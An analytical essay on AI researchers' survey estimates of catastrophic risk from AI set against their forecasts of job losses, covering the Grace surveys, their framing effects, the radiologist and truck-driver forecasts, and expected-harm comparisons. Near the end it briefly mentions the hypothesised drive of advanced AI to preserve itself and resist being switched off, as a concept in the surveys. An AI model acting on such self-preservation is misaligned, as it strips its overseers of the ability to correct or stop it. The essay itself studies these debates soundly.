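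In the White House report of October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council agreed with a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It judged that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", and argued that the government should adopt almost the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. The council thought the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems while funding research on longer-term ones. It also recommended that officials watch for milestones that would show general AI was getting closer.

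This was a reasonable plan if the milestones gave enough warning. Someone who agreed with Yudkowsky that AI advances in jumps would have had less confidence in it.

Both reports conflict with the survey less than they seem to. A panel can rule out an imminent threat even if half its members privately put the chance of an eventual disaster at 5%. A consensus report also tends to include only what every member will sign, so it is a poor guide to how far they disagree. On AlphaGo, however, the panels and the fellows poll both indicate that experts in 2016 did not think a catastrophic AI system was close.

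### The same questions in 2022 and 2023

Katja Grace and various colleagues have since repeated the 2016 survey with almost the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round, which expanded the pool from two conferences to five conferences and a journal and had a response rate of 15%. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that people from the old and new venues held similar opinions, and compared all three rounds.

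| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who replied | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Median for "extremely good" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Wanted more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

(The 49% is the journal version's figure for the answer that the 2017 paper gave as 47% or 48%.)

The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome did not change in seven years, but they became less hopeful about the best outcome and much more supportive of safety research. Nearly all of that shift had happened by the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the alarm of 2023 did not cause it.

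Answers to this question became slightly less extreme after ChatGPT's release. The mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of people who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Opinions still varied widely. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance and one in ten gave it at least 25%, although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

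Russell's argument gained support between 2016 and 2023. The share of respondents who called the problem it describes very important or among the most important in the field rose from 39% to 54%, and the share who thought it harder than other problems rose from 33% to 57%. Even in 2023, respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

In the two later rounds, Grace and colleagues also asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person saw one version of the question:

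| Cause in the question | 2022 median (mean) | 2023 median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% (16%) | 5% (16%) |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% (21%) | 10% (19%) |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | 5% (14%) |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way advances in AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Yet the people who saw the narrower question gave higher numbers in both years. Naming a particular way for disaster to happen probably made it easier to imagine, and this framing effect doubled the median.

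In 2023, respondents also gave a mean probability of 9% to an extremely bad outcome if HLMI exists, but 16% to extinction or severe disempowerment from AI without that condition. The first number should normally be higher, because assuming that the most powerful kind of AI exists makes a disaster from AI more likely. It may be lower because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes in the first question but gave only one probability in the second. The surveys are good evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously, but they are too imprecise to support a calculation that depends on the difference between 5% and 10%.

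### Critics and other surveys

After the 2023 round, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the extinction questions were framed. It connected the survey to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat. It is fair to ask about funding, since the Future of Life Institute, which published Conn's article, also helped to fund the 2016 survey.

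Grace answered the usual criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Much of the funding went to paying respondents, $50 each in 2023, to make the sample more representative. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question that year reached the end, so very few can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. Her most convincing evidence is that respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. They are unlikely to have taken part because they feared those machines.

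A harder objection is that people who write 5% may not mean it. In a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replied that somebody who means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. This is a good answer to the charge that people are rounding badly, but a weaker one to the possibility that they have no stable number in mind and are influenced by the answer format.

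Other surveys have produced lower figures. In 2019, researchers asked 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors the five-outcome question, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Both figures cover only extinction by that date, so they should be lower than Grace's. In another 2022 survey, 36% of 327 researchers who work on language agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

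The largest survey so far seems at first to contradict Grace's. A team at University College London got answers from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Of these, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater (Tech Brew, 2025). The team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Responsible AI UK said the survey "suggests not". In the survey paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) complain that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and draw attention to extreme promises and threats.

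But an open question about what worries people most identifies only their biggest worry. The 2016 YouGov question that asked Britons to pick likely causes of extinction had the same limitation. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well name misinformation first, since it is already happening. This fits Grace's 2023 data, in which 86% of respondents thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a catastrophe from a powerful system with badly set goals ranked seventh of eleven scenarios for extreme concern. The London survey also had a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts, which published a rival survey and so is not a neutral judge.

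There is little newer evidence. Grace ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts still described the results as "coming soon". The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026, a few weeks after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Asked about AI's long-term effect on humanity, 49% expected it to be good and 10% extremely negative. The sample is too small to compare with Grace's, and "a major risk" could mean many things short of extinction. The five-year limit is striking, though, because in March 2016 none of the 80 AAAI fellows expected superintelligence within ten years.

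## Why the same researchers worried about jobs

The surveys asked about catastrophe on the assumption that somebody would eventually build machines far more capable than any that existed in 2016. Researchers who expected job losses did not need that assumption, because companies could already use supervised learning to recognise images, transcribe speech and filter email. Companies had an immediate reason to adopt the software wherever it was cheaper than staff.

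Suppose a firm pays ten clerks $40,000 each to sort incoming forms. It trains a program that sorts 70% of the forms reliably and passes the rest to people, which leaves enough work for three clerks. If the program costs $80,000 a year, the firm's costs fall from $400,000 to $200,000, and seven people need new jobs. They lose their jobs even though the program can only sort forms and remains under the control of the managers, who choose to keep it running.

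Machines had displaced workers before. The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), a White House report published that December, describes the English weavers who smashed looms in the early 1800s to protect their well-paid work. Their fears came true, as machines and less skilled workers replaced many skilled crafts. In the late 20th century, computers took over much of the work of switchboard operators, filing clerks and travel agents. Nobody could point to a similar history of machines nearly wiping out humanity. But the history of automation was also reassuring, because employment in the United States had stayed high throughout.

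### Ng's forecast and his remedies

Ng told the San Francisco conference on 9 March 2016 that AI "will replace jobs in the next couple of years". Higginbotham reports that Ng expected deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, to spread from web search and advertising to farming and reading medical images. He thought the overall effect on society would be good but expected a painful period in which many people would have to retrain.

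Ng suggested a basic income, in which the government pays people a living wage, as one remedy. He doubted that the United States was ready for that and thought paying people to study might work better. A year later, at Stanford, he said AI software would be "in direct competition with a lot of people for jobs" and that Silicon Valley needed to own up to this. According to Lynch, he said the automation of farming had led the country to build its modern school and university system, and he wanted a comparable effort to retrain people who lost work to software. *AI Guru Andrew Ng on the Job Market of Tomorrow*, an interview from after he left Baidu, calls paying people to study a conditional basic income. As a co-founder of Coursera, Ng stood to gain from such a policy, though it may still be a good one.

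Ng's forecast is hard to check because he gave no number. The White House economists noted that shrinking and closing businesses eliminate about 6% of American jobs every three months, while other businesses add slightly more. With 140 million jobs in the economy, about 8.4 million are lost each quarter. AI could have replaced half a million jobs in his "couple of years" without visibly changing the totals.

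### Whether new jobs would replace the old ones

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, made a much bolder forecast a month before the match. He expected machines to be capable of almost any human job within 30 years and asked whether the economy could adapt to unemployment above 50%, according to *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?* (2016). He was speaking at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). *Scientists Warn that Robots and Artificial Intelligence Could Eliminate Work* (Zillman, 2016) reported that several academics there warned of mass unemployment in industries "from transportation to sex work". Selman and Rossi had organised the session, and the programme for AAAS's *Emergence of Intelligent Machines* also lists AI safety and superhuman intelligence among its subjects, so some researchers were evidently thinking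 about both dangers.

*Humans, machines, and the future of work* (Vardi, 2016) opens with Lee's defeat and mentions that Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had called AI an existential risk, then sets that question aside to discuss jobs. Vardi argues from economic data showing that American productivity, output, employment and incomes rose together from the 1950s to the early 1980s. After that, productivity and output kept rising while private employment and median household income flattened. Manufacturing output grew although manufacturing employment fell, and Chinese factories later showed a similar pattern, so the jobs had not all moved to China. He also cites a study that found that only 0.5% of American workers in 2010 worked in industries that had not existed in 2000.

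Vardi compares workers to horses. He imagines two horses talking at the start of the 20th century. One is worried about cars and the other is sure that new technology will create new jobs for horses, but the number of working horses peaked in 1915.

The data are good evidence that growth had stopped benefiting everyone, but weaker evidence that machines were the reason. The White House report also lists slower improvement in education, weaker unions and a lower minimum wage as causes. The 0.5% figure counts new industries rather than new jobs, so a hospital that hires another nurse doesn't increase it. Workers can also retrain, unlike horses. Vardi would reply that retraining is no use once machines can outcompete people at nearly everything. But such machines would come close to general AI, so his most alarming forecast depended on breakthroughs that Ng's did not need.

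Vardi had put the point more sharply at the AAAI's conference that February, where he called the prospect of new jobs for humans "a vacuous promise", according to Camacol News' *High-powered panel tackles the big question* (2016). Brynjolfsson, on the same panel, cited a McKinsey study in which machines could do part of the work in 60% of jobs but all of it in only 5%. Bostrom suggested that people should perhaps strive for things outside the economic system. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, wondered whether we should give up the "obsession" that everybody needs a job. Bostrom and Tegmark, both well known for warning about extinction, seemed the least troubled by unemployment.

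Brynjolfsson agreed that robots were taking jobs, but said they were also creating many new ones. He worried that the new jobs might not balance the lost ones, and HuffPost (2016) quoted him two weeks after the match as saying there is "no economic law that says that's automatically going to happen". The harder problem was who could do the new jobs. In slides from January 2015, Brynjolfsson (2015) wrote that digital technology was changing faster than skills and organisations, leaving millions of people behind. According to Xconomy's *Robots Might Eat Your Job*, he thought machines would take at least 30 to 50 years to make workers obsolete in virtually every industry, and that preparing people for the next decade's jobs was more urgent.

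For example, suppose a town loses 1,000 driving jobs and gains 1,000 nursing jobs. If only 200 of the drivers can become nurses, the town has 800 people out of work and 800 vacancies, even though the total number of jobs has not changed. The White House report describes real losses of this kind among American workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed or a company moved. Ten or more years later, they were still earning at least 10% less than before, and many never got back to their old wages despite the new jobs that had appeared.

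### Truck drivers, surgeons and AI researchers

The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers included questions about particular jobs. Grace and colleagues combined the answers and got a 50% chance that machines could drive a truck better and more cheaply than people by 2027. The date was 2031 for retail sales and 2053 for surgery.

Half the people who got these questions gave the year by which automation would reach a certain probability, and the other half gave the probability for a certain year. AI Impacts published the medians for both groups:

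| | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| Full automation of labour | 90 | 0.01% |
| HLMI | 40 | 10% |

The researchers expected their own job to be automated decades after surgery. They may have been right that research is harder to automate, but they may also have thought so because they knew its difficulties firsthand, while few of them had any experience of performing surgery. Their answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. Those asked when AI research would have a 50% chance of being automated said in 50 years, while those asked how likely it was to be automated within 50 years said 10%.

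Forecasts for truck driving were more consistent. Both groups gave even odds that the job would be automatable within ten years, and the combined dates varied little between respondents who had studied in Asia, Europe and North America. For retail sales, the combined date was 10 years away among those who had studied in Asia and 20 among those who had studied in North America.

All of these dates concern what machines could do, whether or not anybody uses them. A respondent could expect trucks to drive themselves by 2027 and still expect most drivers to keep their jobs for years while companies replaced their fleets and governments changed the law. Some respondents thought the public was too worried. Of the 74 who described the most important misunderstanding of AI, seven named the expectation that it would make humans obsolete.

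### 45 years or 122

The table contains a contradiction, which is even larger in the combined forecasts that Grace and colleagues published. Those forecasts give a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, but of full automation of labour only within 122 years.

HLMI requires machines to beat people at every task, while full automation of labour requires only that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation might arrive before HLMI, if some tasks aren't part of any job, but it can't arrive later. Yet the respondents predicted full automation 77 years after HLMI. They also expected HLMI before the automation of AI research, which is one of the occupations that HLMI would cover.

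Different people answered the two questions, so no individual respondent was necessarily inconsistent. But Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views, and chance probably doesn't explain a gap this large. Among people who gave probabilities, the median probability of HLMI within 20 years was a thousand times the median probability of full automation.

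The most likely explanation is the order of the questions. People who forecast full automation had first considered truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers, and then an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last automated. For that last occupation, the median forecast was a 50% chance of automation in 100 years. After thinking about such a hard case, they gave a late date for all occupations together. People who were asked about "every task" without these earlier questions probably had no hard case in mind.

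This framing effect resembles one in the later surveys' questions about extinction, though there a more specific question made people think the outcome more likely. It is not obvious which group was closer to the truth. The people who gave early dates may have forgotten the difficult jobs, and those who gave late dates may have assumed that nobody would build a robot surgeon because they couldn't imagine one themselves. Quoting only one of the two numbers as the field's forecast leaves out a disagreement of 77 years. The forecasts for truck drivers and retail staff are less affected by this problem, and most of the worry in 2016 was about those jobs.

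### From 9% of jobs to 47%

Estimates of how many jobs were at risk varied just as widely. The Executive Office of the President gave a range of 9% to 47% over the next decade or two. The 47% figure comes from a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, who rated whole occupations. The 9% figure comes from researchers at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They looked at the tasks within each job and counted only jobs that machines could take over completely.

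A method that rates whole occupations might count all school bus drivers as replaceable once buses can drive themselves, but somebody still has to look after the children. The White House economists therefore estimated that automated vehicles threatened only 30% to 40% of school bus driving jobs, compared with 80% to 100% of the 1,678,280 jobs driving heavy trucks. Across all driving jobs, they estimated that automation might eliminate or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million. They warned that this could take years or decades and that the figure left out any new jobs.

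They expected low-paid workers to suffer most. Using Frey and Osborne's ratings, they wrote that 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, but only 4% of jobs paying over $40. In the report's text, the 83% is a share of jobs, but the axis of its chart labels the same number a median probability. HuffPost had reported an earlier version as an 83% chance that these workers would lose their jobs to robots. That goes further than either reading, because Frey and Osborne had estimated what technology could replace, and employers might not use it.

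The White House's summary (2016) said that AI might have no large new effects on the economy, or might cause a much bigger shock. At a minimum, it expected drivers and cashiers to lose their jobs or see them change. The report called it unlikely that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years, but still recommended that the government prepare for job losses by spending more on education, retraining and the safety net.

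Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney who had chaired the AAAI panel, checked whether specialists agreed with Frey and Osborne. Their study had started from 70 occupations that a small group labelled by hand, 37 of them as at risk. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, put the same 70 to much larger groups in January and February 2017 and asked which were at risk in the next two decades:

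| Group | People | Average number at risk, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 |
| Readers of The Conversation, a news site | 473 | 36.5 |

The experts were more cautious than the readers, but they still thought machines threatened more than 40% of the occupations. They also expected human-level machines later. Under the weaker definition of HLMI from Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, while the median reader gave the same chance by 2039.

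The readers are a poor stand-in for the public because they had just read an article about a computer beating top poker players, which also introduced Frey and Osborne's report and invited them to take the survey. Their median answer was 37, the same number of occupations that Frey and Osborne's group had labelled automatable. The results also give every occupation equal weight, whether it has a few thousand workers or millions. The comparison still shows that the experts were less worried than these readers about automation, though a large share of them expected a great deal of it without expecting human-level machines any time soon.

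### The radiologists

Shortly after AlphaGo's win, Maclean's asked Hinton whether AI would make human labour obsolete. He was "pretty confident" that it would not do so within five years, but said people should be thinking about it. Later that year, at a conference in Toronto, he was much more definite about one profession. He compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down, and made the most famous job forecast of 2016. People "should stop training radiologists now", he said, because deep learning would obviously be better than them within five years. Data Skeptic also quotes the end of the remark, "it might be ten years", which other accounts often omit.

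Ng had said something similar. Applied Radiology's *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence* quotes his remark in The Economist that a highly trained radiologist might be in greater danger from machines than the radiologist's own executive assistant is.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in Toronto, recalls that Sutton and Bengio were on stage with Hinton and that neither objected. Gans found Hinton's argument compelling. Reading a scan looked like an ideal job for supervised learning, with a digital image as the input and a diagnosis as the label.

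Ten years later, the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%, an economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) for *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, and hospitals are short of them. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. That year, according to Gans, training programmes offered a record 1,208 places. Training often takes five or six years, so if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, they would have begun to run out of new radiologists in the early 2020s.

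American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, according to Understanding AI's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, but most of them looked for a single condition in one type of image. Diagnosis also takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. Radiologists supervise scans, advise other doctors and teach as well. The government insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

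Demand for scans also grew, partly because AI made them faster and cheaper. Suppose diagnosis takes a third of the time a radiologist spends on each scan, and AI halves it. Each scan then takes five-sixths as much of the radiologist's time. If the number of scans rises by 25%, hospitals need about 4% more radiologists. If AI did all the diagnosis, they would need about 17% fewer. Hinton's conclusion might have been right if AI had taken over all of diagnosis, and if regulators and insurers had allowed it.

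AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects radiologists and AI to read most images together. Gans separates Hinton's prediction about what AI could do, which was within his expertise, from his advice to stop training people, which also depended on law, insurance and what radiologists do all day. This distinction seems right, and it applies equally to Ng.

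Gans also calls radiologists the canary in the coal mine. He thinks we should be more confident that AI will not displace people elsewhere, because radiology looked so easy to automate and has survived. That inference would be too generous for jobs without radiology's protections. Customer service agents, for example, need no medical licence, and no insurer requires that a human give the final answer to a customer.

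### Truck drivers and young workers

Employment of truck drivers has also grown. The White House report counted 1,678,280 heavy truck drivers in May 2015. By May 2025 there were 2,062,040, according to a copy of the official figures in Office Blues' *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers*, an increase of 23%. The two counts may not match exactly because the newer definition, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, includes tow truck drivers, but tow truck drivers are unlikely to account for most of the 384,000 extra jobs. Retail sales, the other job researchers expected machines to master early, still employed 3.9 million Americans in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

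These numbers show that the large job losses people feared for drivers had not happened by 2025. They do not refute the 2016 survey, which asked researchers when a machine would be able to do the job. For truck driving, the researchers forecast a 50% chance by 2027.

The clearest sign of trouble is among people starting out in office work and similar jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

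The 19% is a gap relative to their peers, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. If employment in both groups started at 100 and their peers' stayed there, theirs would have fallen to 81. If their peers' had risen to 125, theirs would be about 101, and the gap would consist entirely of jobs that were never created.

Some critics have offered other causes, such as interest rates, which economists at Google blamed, according to Fortune (2026). The timing gives them some support. A brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, mentions studies that found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. The Federal Reserve started raising rates that March, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But Brynjolfsson and his co-authors report that the gap has widened steadily since they first described it in August 2025,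 which is harder to blame on rate rises from several years earlier. AI is probably part of the cause, though payroll records alone can't show how large a part.

The forecasters of 2016 may have been right that AI could hurt workers long before it became generally intelligent, but they mostly misjudged which jobs were at risk. The White House economists expected AI to hurt people with little education, and estimated that only 1% of workers with a bachelor's degree held highly automatable jobs. They reasoned that AI could not replicate creativity or human judgment. Language models have since made writing and programming much easier to automate, while truck drivers have kept their jobs.

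Brynjolfsson's point from 2015 and 2016, that total employment can hold up while particular people are left behind, has lasted better. Those people now seem to be young applicants with little experience.

Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, but has more recently argued, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, that it may also transform and expand some kinds of work. Ng has moved further and now rejects the idea of an AI "jobpocalypse". The payroll data support him on employment as a whole, but are less reassuring about the entry-level jobs that people would need to use the retraining he proposed in 2016.

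## What explains the difference between the two concerns

In 2016 a researcher could, without contradiction, give AI a 5% chance of causing something like human extinction and still worry more about truck drivers losing their jobs, because concern can mean several things. A person may think an outcome is likely, think it would do enormous harm, or expect it soon. They may also believe that work done now would help, or that the problem is theirs to solve.

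Job losses looked more likely and much nearer than extinction, and people already knew some ways to soften them, such as retraining. Extinction would do far more harm. Responsibility is harder to assign. Ng wanted Silicon Valley to acknowledge the jobs it would destroy, but most of his remedies were for governments and schools to carry out, while AI researchers would have to do most of the technical work of keeping a powerful machine under control. If researchers' level of concern had depended mainly on their own responsibility, they should have worried more about extinction than about jobs.

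Survey answers often mix how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, and they say they can't tell which of the two people meant by "extreme concern". A catastrophe from a system with badly set goals drew extreme concern more often than near-full automation that leaves most people economically powerless. Near-full automation is a much more distant prospect than the loss of driving or office jobs, so this apparent reversal of the 2016 pattern may not mean that views changed.

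Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed with nine statements. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that general AI is too far away to be worth worrying about. These figures add up to 119%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. Some may have had catastrophes from weaker AI in mind. Others may have thought that researchers as a group should be concerned but that they personally had no reason to worry yet.

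### The comparison in numbers

In the 2016 survey results that AI Impacts published, the half of the researchers who gave probabilities for fixed dates put the median chance that machines could drive trucks better and more cheaply than people within ten years at 50%, and the median chance of HLMI in the same period at 1%. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, if HLMI exists, was 5%. Multiplying 1% by 5% gives 0.05%, so by these medians automated truck driving within ten years was roughly a thousand times more likely than HLMI that arrived in that period and turned out disastrously.

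The gap is much smaller over forty years. The other half of the sample gave dates for fixed probabilities, and their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 40 years away. Multiplying 50% by 5% gives 2.5%, which is 50 times the ten-year figure. The estimated chance that truck driving would be automatable within fifty years was 95%.

The wording of the question changes these results greatly. The people who gave HLMI a 1% chance within ten years gave it only a 30% chance within forty, which would make the later figure 1.5% instead of 2.5%. The combined forecast of Grace and colleagues put a 10% chance on HLMI within nine years, which makes the near-term figure 0.5% instead of 0.05%. That forecast is a mean, so a minority who predict very early dates can raise it. The people asked about full automation of labour gave it a median chance of 0% within ten years, which makes the near-term figure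 zero.

The product of the medians is also only a rough guide to what any individual believed. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI at 0.1%, 1% and 20%, and the chance of a disaster if HLMI exists at 1%, 20% and 5%, respectively. The medians are 1% and 5%, and their product is 0.05%. But multiplying each researcher's own two estimates gives 0.001%, 0.2% and 1%, with a median of 0.2%, four times as high.

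The calculation assumes that HLMI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Russell would probably disagree, since an early arrival leaves less time for research on control. The survey question concerned effects "in the long run", so the 0.05% includes disasters that happen much later, as long as the HLMI is built within ten years.

### Weighting by the size of the harm

Multiplying each probability by the number of people affected can reverse which concern ranks higher. The White House counted about 1.68 million heavy truck drivers in the United States. If automation took all their jobs, a 50% chance of it would mean an expected loss of about 840,000 jobs. The world had about 7.5 billion people in 2016, so if the extremely bad outcome killed everyone, a 0.05% chance of it would mean about 3.75 million expected deaths, more than four times the expected job losses.

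Truck driving in one country is a small part of the problem. A 50% chance of losing a billion jobs worldwide would mean an expected loss of 500 million jobs. Jobs would then still come first unless one death counted for more than 133 lost jobs, and reasonable people could disagree about that. Over forty years, a 2.5% chance of extinction raises the expected deaths to about 188 million. Extinction would then come first as long as one death was worse than about five lost jobs, even if the loss of a billion jobs were certain. These figures leave out the people who would never be born, whose loss is a large part of why Bostrom treats extinction as a special category.

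A researcher who put jobs first was therefore probably not ranking the two concerns by expected harm, or did not trust the small probability enough to use it. Distrust would be reasonable, because people's answers to questions about extinction can vary by a factor of much more than a thousand depending on how the question is asked. If the true ten-year chance was a thousand times lower than 0.05%, the expected deaths would fall to 3,750. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much a planner should pay to bring the risk to zero, but the expert guesses it draws on run from 0% for LeCun to almost 100% for Yudkowsky. With estimates this far apart, the calculation can show how much is at stake but not how much anyone should pay.

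Distrust of small, uncertain probabilities has a limit, because someone who ignored all of them would ignore most of the risks that people insure against. The 5% that some researchers answered also became tiny in the calculation only because they thought HLMI was so unlikely to arrive soon.

### Distance in time

Distance is the explanation with the most support in researchers' own words. In the 2016 survey 118 people said how far public concern about AI came from misunderstandings, and 74 of them described the most important one. These were among the commonest kinds of answer:

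| What people misunderstand | Answers |
|---|---|
| They underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate | 13 |
| They imagine AI in control of people or in conflict with them | 11 |
| They overestimate what AI can do now | 10 |
| They underestimate how hard general, open-ended tasks are | 9 |
| They expect humans to become obsolete | 7 |
| They are too influenced by fiction | 7 |
| They expect AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 |

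Grace read all the answers and thought that the three categories about distance, current ability and general tasks expressed basically the same view (*What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, 2017). In her paraphrase, the impressive examples are a large share of what AI can do, AI often fails on slight variations of them, and even building a machine that could live successfully as a rat seems wildly ambitious. The three categories have 32 entries in total, but these may come from fewer people because AI Impacts put some answers in more than one category.

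Grace also suspected that researchers had misunderstood the disagreement. She thought they often assume that nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen, and therefore conclude that anyone who is worried expects dangerous AI soon. But Bostrom and Russell both worried about a machine they thought was probably decades away, so telling them it was far off would not have answered their concern.

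Later surveys make it possible to test whether researchers put off safety research mainly because HLMI seemed far away. If they did, support for the research should have risen as the expected date came closer. In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. The date was 2060 in both *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a follow-up run in 2019, and the 2022 survey. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of researchers who wanted more priority for safety research rose from 49% to 68%. Between 2022 and 2023, the date moved 13 years closer, to 2047, but the share rose by only two points.

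So most of the change in attitude came while the predicted dates stayed the same. Other things may have mattered more in those years, such as seeing AI systems misbehave or meeting colleagues who worked on safety. The test is rough, since different people answered each time and the question was about priority relative to existing effort, which had grown. How far away the threat seems can also matter a great deal to an individual, as it did to Bengio, without explaining why the whole field changed.

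### Whether anyone could work on it

Another explanation is that researchers saw nothing useful to do. Ng had said in 2015 that he didn't, and 63% of survey respondents rated Russell's problem less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* offered practical work, using a cleaning robot as its example and listing experiments to try. Few respondents had seen it, since it came out on 21 June 2016, a week before the survey closed.

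A shortage of methods probably explains part of the reluctance in 2016 to prioritize Russell's problem. By 2023 that explanation was much weaker, because researchers had spent seven years on such problems and companies were using some of the results in their products. Yet respondents still did not generally put work on Russell's problem ahead of other work. A researcher can know that methods exist and still think that somebody else should use them, or that work on another problem will produce results sooner.

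A researcher who worried about jobs could name policies that had little to do with AI, such as retraining and unemployment benefits, which governments had provided for generations. Nobody had an equally familiar policy for a machine that resists being switched off.

### How much thought researchers had given it

People who worry about extinction sometimes say that other researchers have never thought about it. The 2016 figures give this claim limited support. When asked how much they had thought about when HLMI would be developed, 33% of respondents said very little or a little, 28% a moderate amount, and 39% a lot or a great deal. But the question was only about timing, and someone can think hard about when HLMI will arrive without considering what it might do.

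Respondents to the 2023 survey also reported how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median probability of 9% to extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about the subject could raise people's estimates, but that people who are already worried also have more reason to think about it.

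One table in the same paper suggests a far larger difference. In it, 71% of people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome of HLMI more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But another table gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Only 38% of the whole sample gave 10% or more. The gap between 5% and 9% is better evidence, and it is too small to explain why some researchers dismiss the danger and others devote their careers to it.

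### Field's survey and the two camps

Field tested a related idea, that sceptics are unfamiliar with the concepts behind the worry. He emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), and about 10% responded. Around two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship that also supported Field's study.

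The experts tended to fall into two camps. One camp saw AI as a controllable tool and was more likely to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other saw advanced AI as closer to an agent, expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and thought researchers should be concerned. Experts who wanted general AI soon were also more confident that people could switch it off.

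Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The term refers to the idea behind Russell's coffee robot, that staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

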